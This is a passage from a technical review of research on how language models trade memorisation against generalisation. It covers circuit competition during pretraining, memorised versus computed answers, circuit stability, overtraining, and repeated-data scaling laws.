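According to Wen and colleagues, a model has limited capacity, so general circuits compete with shallow ones that formed earlier, and recent training data influences which kind prevails. To test the role of data, they continued training an intermediate OLMo 3 32B checkpoint on different selections of pretraining data. When the data was chosen at random, the model's answer+1 score kept fluctuating. The model settled on the pattern when trained on data that had coincided with more pattern-matching in the original run, and on the right answers when trained on data that had coincided with better generalisation.

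This is evidence that data affects the swings, because the behaviour changed when the researchers changed the data. But the experiment was small and preliminary, and it used a single test. It is also unclear what in the data was responsible, since OLMo 3's data was in random order and successive portions should have contained nearly the same mixture of text. Removing or adding particular kinds of document, as Chen and colleagues did for induction heads, could identify the cause.

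The researchers also tested the common idea that simpler solutions generalise better. They calculated seven measures of complexity at each checkpoint, including the effective rank of the model's internal activity and how similar the gradients were for different examples. For each measure, they picked the layer where it best predicted accuracy. Average correlations over 14 datasets were between 0.35 and 0.56, but a random measure reached about 0.4 when its layer was picked the same way. The same measure could rise with accuracy in one layer and fall with it in another, and checkpoints that generalised well could have either high or low rank.

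The failure of these measures makes a general link between simplicity and generalisation less likely, but it does not refute the OLMoE results, which use a different measure, pathway distance. In the original blog post of May 2026, Wen and colleagues say they have become more sceptical of any simple account in which a model first absorbs its data and then compresses it.

### Measured behaviour and inferred circuits

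The post described the two modes as "distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits". The abstract of the September paper makes only the more cautious claim that the data "may decide which circuits win". That caution is appropriate because the researchers measured the model's answers and did not trace a circuit for either mode. The same swing could occur whether a general circuit broke and re-formed or stayed intact while another circuit outweighed it.

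*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows what more direct evidence could look like. Its prompts define endings for made-up words: "-or" for big, "-il" for small, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. After examples of three combinations, such as "big one zud = zud-or-um", the model has to complete "big many wug". Following the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", but copying the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

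At many checkpoints, the researchers blocked attention from the answer position to one part of the prompt and measured how the preference between the two answers changed. Early in the training of OLMo-2-7B, blocking attention to the ending in the closest example had a larger effect than blocking attention to the word "many" in the question. This reversed between 336 and 630 billion tokens. Accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could write the right form without a list of options at about 3.6 trillion, or about 500 tokens per parameter.

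This is also a delay between an internal change and a visible ability, and the evidence for it comes from interventions. The direction of change briefly reversed in OLMo-2-13B and switched back and forth repeatedly in an older OLMo model. Most of the other model series the researchers followed never learned the task reliably.

They also tested whether copying was hiding an existing general ability. Disabling the five heads that most favoured the copied answer shifted the balance between the answers, but did not make the model follow the definitions. In another model, they penalised ten copying heads during further training until those heads almost stopped attending to the misleading ending, but the model still never wrote the right form. Suppressing copying was therefore not enough on this task, and the models had to build the general ability.

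OLMo 3 32B may be different, because it could do the subtractions shortly before and after its collapse at 2.19 trillion tokens. Its stable scores on ordinary word problems also suggest that it had not forgotten arithmetic. Researchers could test this at the collapsed checkpoint by blocking the attention that continues the sequence of answers. If the model then answered 8 instead of 33, the subtraction circuit would still be there, and the collapse would be a change in which circuit controls the answer. If it still failed, they could copy activity from the 2.17-trillion-token checkpoint into the failing one, layer by layer, to look for the step that had broken.

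## Do memorised answers come from different circuits than worked-out ones?

Varma and colleagues explain grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, but competing circuits can still share parts. A model could use one set of parts to recall memorised answers and another to work out the rest, or it could run the same computation every time and change the result where it has stored a different answer. If the parts are separate, a developer could remove memorised text without making the model worse at anything else, whereas removing it may damage other abilities that rely on shared parts.

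### Memorising a wrong sum

Suppose the training data contains the false sum 42 + 58 = 137. A model can reproduce it only by memorising it, because adding gives 100. If the same model answers 106 when given 87 + 19, a sum it has never seen, it has also learned to add. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) begin *Reason to Rote* with this example and ask how one model can both memorise false sums and add correctly.

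They trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers and gave 5% of the sums random wrong answers. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the correct digit, so adding correctly could not produce any part of it. By the end of training, the model reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and still got nearly all new sums right.

The model learned to add before it memorised the wrong answers, the reverse of the order in grokking. By step 4,000, it gave the right answer to almost every mislabelled sum, although its training data contained only the wrong one. After step 5,000, it began to replace these right answers with the memorised ones. Addition probably came first because learning it lowers the loss on 95% of the sums at once, while storing a wrong answer helps with only one.

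Du and colleagues used the logit lens to read the first digit of the answer at each layer, to see whether the model still added after it had memorised the wrong answers. One layer before the last, the lens gave the correct digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. The model therefore seems to work out at least part of the correct answer and then override it. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the model completed the rest of the correct answer almost perfectly. They saw the same two stages in a model with about 500 million parameters, also trained from scratch.

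### Does the memorised answer need the computation?

The logit lens shows that the correct digit is readable, but it doesn't show that the model uses that digit to produce the wrong one. Du and colleagues tested this with two-hop questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?". Adam's mentor is Drew, and Drew has a crush on Helen, so the answer is Helen. Some training questions had a random wrong name as their answer. A model could memorise such a name by linking the question directly to it, without finding Drew.

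The researchers trained a simple classifier to identify Drew from the model's activity, then removed the directions the classifier relied on. They repeated this until a new classifier was right less than 10% of the time. The memorised wrong names became much less likely, especially when the researchers removed the information at layer 2. Right answers to new questions dropped even more.

This is good but not conclusive evidence that Du and colleagues' model uses the general computation to recall its exceptions. "Adam" and "mentor" together determine "Drew", so removing all trace of Drew may also remove some information about the question itself, which any method of recall would need.

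The memorising circuit also contained most of the generalising circuit, but this is weaker evidence. Li and Subramani found large overlaps even between circuits for unrelated tasks, and in the addition model the memorising circuit had so many connections that it would overlap with almost any other circuit.

The model seems to recall memorised wrong answers from many small clues spread across the sum. Attention heads that read the thousands digits of both numbers were essential for getting the first digit of new sums right, but less important for memorised answers. Switching off the heads that read the hundreds digits hardly affected new sums, but harmed memorised answers about as much as switching off the thousands-digit heads did. These results showed that memorised answers do not work like entries in a lookup table, where losing any part of the key loses the entry.

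In the addition model, the researchers traced the change to single neurons. One training example gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. Before memorisation, the most important neuron for this example responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Afterwards it still responded strongly to most of them, but its activity for 3536 + 4028 had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. Du and colleagues call such exceptions "outlier heuristics".

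Patching in MLP activity from before memorisation removed most of the model's memorised answers but had little effect on new sums. The stored exceptions therefore depend on the general computation, which hardly depends on them. This agrees with the rules-and-facts model, in which a network can correct its answer to one stored example with very little effect on others.

The models were small, and only a few per cent of their training labels were wrong. Du and colleagues note that generalisation would collapse with enough wrong labels. Reciting a passage may also work differently from storing a wrong sum, because there is usually no single right continuation for the model to compute and then override.

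### Starting a memorised passage and continuing it

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the circuits that recite text in GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model. They gave it the first 50 tokens of about 16 million Wikipedia excerpts and kept the 4,047 for which it produced exactly the next 50. They then shortened each opening until the model no longer followed the original text. At that point they built two sets of paired prompts:

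- *Starting to recite.* After a sentence opening about a South Korean fencer, the original text has a full stop, but the model prefers "who". The paired prompt is a similar opening about a sprinter, from text the model has not memorised, after which it does predict a full stop.
- *Continuing to recite.* Both prompts describe the same Polish weightlifter. One adds the original full stop, and the model continues with "He", as in the original. The other adds "who", and the model continues with "competed".

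Patching between the prompts in each pair identified a circuit of 141 connections (0.43% of the model's total) for starting a recitation and one of 14 connections for continuing it. When Lasy and colleagues corrupted the starting circuit while the model was continuing a passage, the model's accuracy on the next memorised token fell from 97% to about 13%. The continuing circuit reproduced only 41% of the intended effect on the starting task. They conclude that only the starting circuit can both start and continue a recitation. One of their hypotheses is that a small mechanism triggers recitation, while the text itself is stored across much of the model.

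However, the prompts do not isolate memorisation very well. In the first set, the full stop comes from a sentence the model has not memorised, so the circuit may just choose between ending a sentence and adding "who". In the second set, the last token differs, and "He" is a natural way to begin a sentence after a full stop, so the fourteen connections might carry little more than the identity of that token. Lasy and colleagues doubt that the smallest circuit is complete. Both circuits also performed poorly when they replaced activity with zeros or averages instead of activity from the paired prompt.

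In tests on program code, stopping a recitation was much easier than producing one. Corrupting the 14-connection circuit cut the model's accuracy on memorised tokens from 78% to 10%. In the opposite test, restoring clean activity in that circuit raised accuracy only from 10% to 13%. Many kinds of damage could disturb a recitation, so the second test is better evidence of whether the circuit holds what the model needs to recite.

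### Removing recitation from a larger model

Another way to test for separation is to remove a model's memorised text and see which other abilities suffer. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, did this with the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2. (Merullo also led the study of names and coloured objects, with a different team.)

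Their method estimates how sharply the loss would rise if the weights changed in a particular direction, averaged over about 20 million tokens. This sharpness is called curvature. A direction that many texts rely on has high average curvature. A direction that matters for a single memorised passage has very little, because changing it makes no difference to the other texts. For each weight matrix, the estimate is

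curvature of a direction ≈ λ × μ

where μ measures how strongly the incoming activity uses the direction and λ how strongly its output affects the loss. In the MLP blocks of three late layers, the researchers kept the directions with the highest curvature, which made up 60% of the total, and removed the rest.

Exact recitation of training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous quotations, which the researchers had not used to tune the method, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The effect on other abilities varied widely:

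| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Recitation and logical reasoning therefore depend on partly different directions in the weights, even within the same MLP blocks. The edit also did some general harm, raising perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8.

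The loss in arithmetic is harder to explain. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. The edit may have removed memorised sums or a precise method of calculation that few texts require. Merullo and colleagues say their results cannot settle which. Low curvature shows that a direction is rarely needed, but not that it stores memorised answers. Factual recall shows a similar pattern. The model still recalled common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, about as well as before, but its score on company chief executives fell by 78%.

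An image classifier gave a clearer result, because the researchers had assigned random labels to 10% of its training images. Before the same kind of edit, the classifier gave the memorised label for 82% of these images and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the memorised label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. Like Du and colleagues' addition model, it had kept much of its ability to find the right answer despite having memorised a different one.

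Other evidence for separate circuits is much weaker. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report that early layers recall facts and later layers reason, but their table lists layers 1 and 2 among the three that specialise in reasoning. They analysed a single model with 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts. Some of the reasoning prompts were puzzles about unfamiliar languages, which differ from a question about a capital city in many ways besides requiring reasoning. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) discusses work by Hong and colleagues in which a single direction in a model's activity distinguishes reasoning prompts from factual ones, and points out that this direction may change as training continues.

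### Can circuits predict generalisation?

If one circuit can produce both memorised and worked-out answers, finding the circuit is not enough to tell whether a model will generalise. Another approach is to check whether the model uses the same circuit for every version of a task. Alan Sun calls this property circuit stability in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (ACL 2025).

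Sun doesn't divide connections into those inside and outside a circuit. Each connection *e* gets a score for its importance instead:

*c*(*e*) = average change in the model's performance when *e* is ablated

The full list of scores is the model's "soft circuit" for that set of questions. To measure stability, one divides the task into subtasks, finds the soft circuit for each, and compares them:

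stability = average rank correlation between the soft circuits of two subtasks

Rank correlation depends only on order, so if three connections score 5, 3 and 1 on one subtask and 50, 20 and 10 on another, the correlation is 1. If the task can be divided in several ways, the measure uses the division with the lowest average.

In the first experiment, Gemma-2-2B added numbers with one to eight digits, which gave 64 subtasks. Subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 formed roughly five groups. Sums with a longer first number were mostly in a different group from sums with a longer second number, although swapping the numbers doesn't change the answer. Each row below compares two subtasks from different groups:

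| Subtask | Accuracy | Compared with | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 digits + 2 digits | 70% | 2 digits + 6 digits | 47% |
| 6 digits + 6 digits | 67% | 6 digits + 7 digits | 22% |
| 8 digits + 3 digits | 34% | 3 digits + 8 digits | 33% |

The first two rows support Sun's argument that the model has not learned one general method of adding. The third shows that different circuits need not mean different accuracy. The number of groups depends on the cut-off. At 0.4, all 64 subtasks form a single group, and as the cut-off approaches 1, each subtask becomes its own group.

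The second experiment tested phi-1.5 on logical expressions. If an expression contains only "not" and a truth value, brackets make no difference to the answer, so a model that has learned how "not" works should use the same circuit with or without them. Phi-1.5 used significantly different circuits, and adding brackets lowered its accuracy by 40%. If an expression also contains "and", brackets can change the answer. For example, "(not False) and False" is false, while "not (False and False)" is true. The circuits differed for these expressions too, but accuracy was steadier.

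Sun concludes that stability is good only where the task calls for the same method. This is reasonable, but it makes the measure harder to test, because different circuits can count as a failure in one case and a success in another. A researcher would have to say in advance how they should count in each case.

The link between stability and accuracy is also only a correlation. Sun measured both on the same subtasks and did not change the circuits to see whether accuracy improved. In a third experiment, prompting two larger models to reason step by step raised both their stability and their accuracy on questions about sport, but the prompt could have caused the two changes independently. The stability measure also misses cases like those Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia, where different parts carry out the same steps.

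### Stability during training

*Understanding Knowledge Acquisition and Release in Language Models via Circuits*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, applies the idea to changes over time. It hypothesises that a model groks a task precisely when its circuits become more stable across subtasks, and forgets the task when they become less stable. A case study of Llama-3.2-1B supported this for tasks including factual recall, logical and common-sense reasoning, and bias tests. The paper suggests that researchers could therefore detect a shift to generalisation using only the training set. That would be especially useful for language models, whose training data is so large that unseen test questions are hard to find.

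The evidence comes from one model with about a billion parameters, and it shows that stability and generalisation change together. A rise in stability could cause generalisation, result from it, or follow from something else that training changes.

A related measure, how densely a model's circuits are connected, can rise during both learning and forgetting, so a developer could not tell from a rise alone which was happening. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that density rose as models learned new concepts and levelled off after about five passes over the data. When the models forgot the concepts, density rose at first and then fell.

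### What a developer could learn about an unfamiliar model

A developer could use circuit stability to decide where to test a model more thoroughly. If the model uses different circuits for 6-digit + 2-digit sums and for the same sums with the numbers swapped, both orders would be worth checking. But there is no general threshold for stability, since Sun's cut-off of 0.6 applied to one task and one model. The developer also has to know which versions of the task should need the same method. Testing accuracy on every version gives a more direct answer when that is easy to do. The measure would be more valuable if circuits on short sums predicted accuracy on longer, untested ones. The routing and complexity measures from studies of pretraining would need to be tested in the same way.

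*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) compares classifiers' circuits for each class, using only their weights, and ranks the networks by their expected accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data. The paper proves that a network approaching perfect accuracy on such data must keep the same circuit for each class and use different circuits for different classes. A network with such circuits could still make mistakes.

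*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct method for individual answers. In one task, a model has to determine whether an item's price lies between two amounts. Researchers already knew that the model compares the price with each limit, and where in its activity the results appear. To predict whether the model will be right when the prices are in lira instead of dollars, Huang and colleagues copy that activity from the lira question into runs on familiar dollar questions. If those runs then give the model's lira answer, the known mechanism is still producing it, and the answer is more likely to be right.

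Across five tasks, this method distinguished right from wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs better than earlier methods, improving the standard score for such predictions by an average of 13.84%. On familiar inputs, the model's own confidence was about as good a guide. Unlike Sun's experiments, the method predicts behaviour on new inputs. However, it works only when someone has already found the mechanism and has labelled examples of the task, and nobody has both for most of what a newly released model can do.

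## Does longer training make a language model generalise better?

Training a language model for longer could make it generalise better if long training favours general circuits over memorised answers, but the effect depends on whether the text is fresh or repeated. On fresh text, a model usually keeps improving, although it may also become easier to damage in later training. On repeated text, it improves for a limited number of passes and then gets worse at predicting new text. Strong weight decay can reduce that decline.

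### Fresh text: a better but more fragile model

OLMo-1B's benchmark scores rose throughout its pretraining on 3 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in that run on the same assistant conversations, a step known as instruction tuning. Afterwards, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did over 2% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token one on several standard benchmarks, and up to 3% worse on a test of following instructions. It performed about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

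The researchers call this *catastrophic overtraining*, though the loss was only 2–3%. Both checkpoints were far past the compute-optimal point, at roughly 2,300 and 3,000 tokens per parameter. When the researchers trained the checkpoints to handle images instead, the later ones were better at the new task but lost more of their old abilities.

Springer and colleagues propose that a model becomes more sensitive to changes in its weights as pretraining goes on. To test this, they trained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer. The benefit of extra text outweighed this growing sensitivity early in training but not later, and the turning point came earlier when more noise was added. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate,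 which sets the size of each weight update, had the same effect as noise.

They also derived the turning point mathematically for a simple linear network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weakest last. Learning one more pattern of strength σ changes the loss of the noisy network by approximately

change in loss ≈ (2*d*γ² − σ) × σ

where *d* is the width of the network and γ the amount of noise. Suppose 2*d*γ² is 0.5. A pattern of strength 2 changes the loss by (0.5 − 2) × 2 = −3, a large improvement. A pattern of strength 0.2 changes it by (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.2 = +0.06, so the noisy network would have been better off without it. The last patterns to be learned add little, and noise in the weights that encode them costs more than they are worth.

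A lower learning rate during fine-tuning helps preserve the model's old abilities, but may leave it worse at the new task. For the small models, Springer and colleagues used the learning rate that worked best for each of six new tasks. Even then, long enough pretraining made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting general text for four of the tasks, and worse at the new task for two.

### How well the result has held up

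*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) used a similar set-up with four models of about 1 billion parameters. All four lost some general ability during instruction tuning, and they lost more at higher learning rates, even among models that fitted the new data equally well. At higher learning rates, the main patterns of activity in the residual stream also moved further from those of the original model.

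The reason seems to be that large steps lower the loss less for each unit they shift the activity. Suppose a small step lowers the loss by 0.10 and shifts the activity by 1 unit. A step twice as large shifts it by 2 units but might lower the loss by only 0.16. To lower the loss by 1.6, the model needs either 16 small steps, with a total shift of 16 units, or 10 large ones, with a total shift of 20. A developer can therefore fit the same data with less forgetting by taking more, smaller steps, which makes the trade-off that Springer and colleagues describe less severe.

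Rofin and colleagues attribute overtraining to the way developers lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. Smaller steps let a model settle where the loss rises sharply if the weights move, so the same fine-tuning does more damage. This could have affected the OLMo-1B result, because all the checkpoints came from one run and the later ones had a lower learning rate as well as more training. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. However, longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates. Rofin and colleagues did not find the same pattern in a short check on SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters.

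The main evidence in both studies comes from models with about a billion parameters or fewer. Wen and colleagues also compared two checkpoints of the much larger OLMo 3 32B. The later checkpoint gained less from the same mathematics training, which agrees with the evidence from smaller models, but the model's abilities were fluctuating rather than steadily declining.

OLMo-1B was still improving until it was fine-tuned, so these results don't show that the extra pretraining made it generalise worse. The harm is a form of forgetting, and neither study looked at which circuits the model lost.

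### Repeated text can damage induction heads

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) provide the clearest link between repetition and circuits in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained models at Anthropic on 100 billion tokens each, typically with 90% fresh tokens and 10% copies of a small selection of text. A model with 800 million parameters, trained on 100 copies of a selection making up 0.1% of the data, predicted new text only about as well as a model half its size. The harm was much smaller with far fewer or far more copies.

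They suggest that memorisation is most harmful when the model can store the repeated text but needs much of its capacity to do so. Their rough arithmetic shows why training might favour such a bad bargain. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and a model half as large has a loss of about 2.2. If the larger model gives up half its effective size to memorise the repeated 10% perfectly, its average training loss is

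0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so the training loss improves while the model gets worse at everything else.

The repeated text may not fill that much of the model. At a loss of 2.0, each token carries about 2.9 bits, so 100 million tokens carry about 290 million bits. That is a tenth of the model's capacity by Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, but nearly half by Song and Ye's figure of 0.785. The explanation fits well only with Song and Ye's figure.

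Hernandez and colleagues then tested copying, which they treat as a form of generalisation. They gave models the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel eleven times in a row. When 3% of the training tokens were text repeated at the most harmful frequency, some models copied only as well as models a third of their size trained without repeats. Their general ability to predict new text fell by the equivalent of at most a 15% reduction in size.

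Training on repeated text also weakened induction heads. On random sequences, the models' heads found the right earlier token about as well as those of models a third smaller. In a tiny model with two attention layers, the effect was large for some names. For example, the tokeniser splits "unDursleyish" into several pieces. After several mentions of "Dursley" and then "unDurs", a normal model gave the next piece, "ley", a probability of 68%, while the model trained on repeated text gave it 0.4%.

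Because the researchers controlled the amount of repetition, this is good evidence that repetition damages both induction heads and copying. The link between the two is less certain. When the researchers examined the two-layer model more closely, they could not tell whether its induction head had become less active or other heads were interfering with it. The disproportionate harm to induction heads also appeared only when a fairly small share of the training tokens were repeats.

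Fine-tuning can reverse much of the damage from repeated training data. In one case, half of the training tokens were repeats, and the model performed like one a tenth of its size. When it was fine-tuned on fresh program code, it soon forgot the repeated text. But it still only matched a model 1.6 times smaller that had trained on code from scratch, so it did worse than it would have with no pretraining.

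### Why more passes stop helping

From its second pass through the training data onward, a model can lower its training loss by storing details of particular passages. Those details don't help it predict new text and can make its predictions worse.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how to train a language model with unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens of web text. The standard approach is to make more passes over the data and use a larger model, but both eventually raised the loss on new text. Even with the best number of passes for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

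Most developers set weight decay to 0.1, a value that Kim and colleagues trace to the recipe for GPT-3. They searched for the best combination of weight decay, learning rate and number of passes for each model size:

| Parameters | Best number of passes | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

For the two largest models, the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, larger models were consistently better, and the loss followed

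loss ≈ 0.05 / *N*^1.02 + 3.43

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. The formula predicts that no single model trained this way on these 200 million tokens would get below 3.43, whatever its size.

This fits Varma and colleagues' account of grokking, in which weight decay favours circuits that need only small weights. Storing every passage should take larger weights than learning what the passages have in common. But Kim and colleagues measured only the models' performance, so their results don't show that this is why weight decay helped.

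Kim and colleagues went below the limit for a single model of any size by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each were enough. Kim and colleagues point to a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which each model learns only some of the useful features in the data and different models learn different ones. If so, a single model can miss features that it won't learn from further passes over the data. Models in a group also worked best with more passes and less weight decay than a model used alone. These settings make each model overfit more but improve the averaged predictions.

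Kim and colleagues estimate that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well as averaging more models and making each one larger. When they trained one small model to imitate a group of eight, it kept most of the benefit of averaging.

### Scaling laws for limited text

Two groups have since tried to predict how repetition, model size and weight decay interact. In May 2026, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes. They kept Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, counted repeated tokens as if they were new, and added a penalty. In its simplest form, the penalty is

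extra loss = *P* × *R* × *N* / *U*

where *R* is the number of passes after the first, *N* the number of parameters, *U* the number of unique tokens and *P* a constant measured from the training runs. Chai and Xiong's formula uses the same combination of quantities, so two groups have independently arrived at almost the same rule. In a more detailed version that fits better, each additional pass does more harm than the one before.

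Under Muennighoff and colleagues' earlier law, extra passes can become useless but never harmful, and the law favours smaller models with more passes. The new law often favours larger models with fewer passes. For 500 million unique tokens and the same amount of computation, the old law led to a model with 950 million parameters and 7 passes, which reached a perplexity of 19.3. The new law led to one with 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes, which reached 17.7. Lovelace and colleagues trained the models that each law recommended, which is a stronger test than a good fit to existing results.

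Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut *P* by about 70%. The learning rate and other settings stayed the same, so the improvement comes from weight decay. However, the higher weight decay gave worse results when models saw their data only once. It is worthwhile only when a developer has enough computing power to train on limited text repeatedly.

The June 2026 study, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, returned to Kim and colleagues' case of unlimited computation. (It is not by the Xu who followed induction heads through training.) For a model with 664 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens, the results were:

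| Training method | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| 1 pass | 5.02 |
| 32 passes, weight decay 0.1 | 3.82 |
| 16 passes, weight decay 1.6 | 3.37 |
| The same, with an added loss on partly masked text | 3.33 |

Repeating the data therefore worked much better than stopping after one pass, and the right settings added a further gain. Between the second and third rows, the typical probability of the correct next token rises by a factor of about 1.6. The third run also had a higher learning rate, so weight decay may not account for the whole gain.

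In the last row, the model also trains on copies of the text with random tokens hidden. A memorised passage is harder to recognise when some of its words are missing, so the model has to rely more on patterns that still hold without them. Xu and colleagues estimate that masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. Its effect on benchmark scores is harder to judge, because the largest gain, from 45% to 55% accuracy, was on a yes-or-no test where guessing would give 50%.

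Their scaling law, called SoftQ, replaces the separate terms for model size and data with a single combined one:

loss = *E* + (*A*/*N*^ρ + *B*/*U*^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

In SoftQ, the larger of the two inner terms has the most influence, so the scarcer resource limits the model. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts that going from 100 million to 400 million unique tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for every model, but in the experiments larger models gained more. SoftQ captures this difference. When the researchers fitted both formulas to smaller datasets and predicted the results for 400 million tokens, SoftQ's typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

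The recommended numbers of passes look contradictory because the studies asked different questions:

| Study | Computation | Passes | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Unlimited | 8–16 | 0.8–3.2 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | Fixed | 2–6 | 0.1, or 1.0 with more computation |
| Xu and colleagues | Unlimited | 16–64 | 0.1–3.2 |

A developer with fixed computation must use a smaller model to make more passes over the text, but one with unlimited computation can increase both model size and the number of passes. In Xu and colleagues' results, small models with more text did best with up to 64 passes and ordinary weight decay, while the largest model with the least text needed 16 passes and a weight decay of 3.2. All three studies used at most a few billion unique tokens, and Lovelace and colleagues caution that their numbers may not hold for the largest models.

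The spacing of repeats may also matter. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* reports preliminary experiments in which a model with 100 million parameters was trained repeatedly on the same 800 million tokens of mathematics. Its accuracy peaked after about 30 passes when a small amount of web text was mixed in, and after about 125 with three times as much, which also put more time between repeats. The model largely forgot a passage within 1 to 5 billion tokens of other training, so a later repeat could be useful again. But the runs with longer gaps also had more varied text, and adding 6% web text helped far more than the slight increase in spacing could explain.

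### Better loss does not identify the circuits

In their studies, Kim, Lovelace, Xu and their respective colleagues evaluated models by their predictions and benchmark scores and did not look for circuits. A model's loss on new text could fall because it has built more reusable circuits, because it knows more common phrases and facts, or because memorised passages interfere less with what it had already learned. In Nanda and colleagues' small transformer, the wave circuit could already solve new sums well before the memorised answers disappeared, so performance can improve without a new circuit.

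Researchers could begin to distinguish between these possibilities by repeating Hernandez and colleagues' tests on models trained with weak and strong weight decay. If strong weight decay works by protecting general circuits, it should preserve copying and induction heads more than it improves the overall loss.

### Gwern's proposal: a huge model and very little text

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern, 2024) proposes a far more radical idea. Gwern recorded it in April 2024 and released the full essay in 2026, with a confidence rating of "unlikely". The essay starts from the fact that people generalise well, even though they learn from far less text than language models and forget most of it. Language models can recite whole pages, yet make mistakes that no person with the same knowledge would make.

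Gwern's explanation is that ordinary training stops at the nearest good solution, a mixture of memorised text and shortcuts. The solution that generalises is further away, and a model needs three things to reach it:

- *Enormous size.* The model would have over 10 trillion parameters, and perhaps 100 trillion, to give training many possible routes between solutions.
- *Little but varied text.* About 100 million words, filtered for quality and variety, would give the model few chances to improve by memorising more.
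- *High learning rates.* The learning rate would repeatedly rise and fall. Large steps would throw, or "catapult", the model out of its current solution, and small ones would let it settle into a better one.

Gwern expects such a model to look like a failure for most of its training and then suddenly improve at many tasks, as in grokking.

Goedecke restates the argument without the comparison to brains. In this version, language models generalise worse than people because they have not grokked their main subjects. Grokking requires training an oversized model for a long time on a small dataset, and AI companies do the reverse. The conclusion is that someone should try this kind of training, which he estimates would cost a few tens of billions of dollars. Goedecke is undecided about whether the idea is right, and thinks it is an open question whether language has rules deep enough to grok.

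The two versions differ on memorisation. Goedecke wants a huge model so that it can memorise as much of the data as possible and then generalise from it. Gwern also describes an early memorisation phase, but expects the model to retain little of its training text, because large steps keep changing the weights that would store it.

Several findings from smaller models count against the proposal. Varma and colleagues found that training on too little data does not push networks to stop memorising, and Zhu and colleagues found that larger models needed more data to generalise well. A dataset with only the bare minimum of text for each skill could fall below the amount needed to generalise on many of them, and no amount of extra training would then help. Rofin and colleagues' experiments support the idea that high learning rates move a model further from its starting point, but the result was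 more forgetting, with no sign of a better general solution.

Goedecke cites two cases in which training on limited text did not produce a leap in generalisation. One is BabyLM, a yearly contest to train the best model on a very small dataset, which has run for four years. The other is an experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model. He expects Gwern to reply that these models were far too small to memorise enough of their data, and perhaps were not trained for long enough.

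The first part of that reply is weaker than it sounds, because Kim and colleagues' largest model probably had room for its whole training set. At a loss of about 3.4, the 200 million training tokens carry roughly 1 billion bits. The model could store 5 billion bits at Morris and colleagues' rate, and about 1.1 billion even at Song and Ye's. Its loss still followed a smooth curve with no sudden jump. The second part is stronger, since Kim and colleagues' best runs made only 8 or 16 passes over the data, while grokking experiments often need thousands. Xu and colleagues did train a 664-million-parameter model for 500 passes, and its loss was lowest at pass 141, but that model filled in masked words instead of predicting the next one.

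None of these runs properly tests the proposal, because none combined an enormous model with a learning rate that rises repeatedly. Gwern writes that there is essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion parameters, or on repeatedly raising the learning rate in large models. Goedecke guesses that the big AI companies have not tried the proposal.

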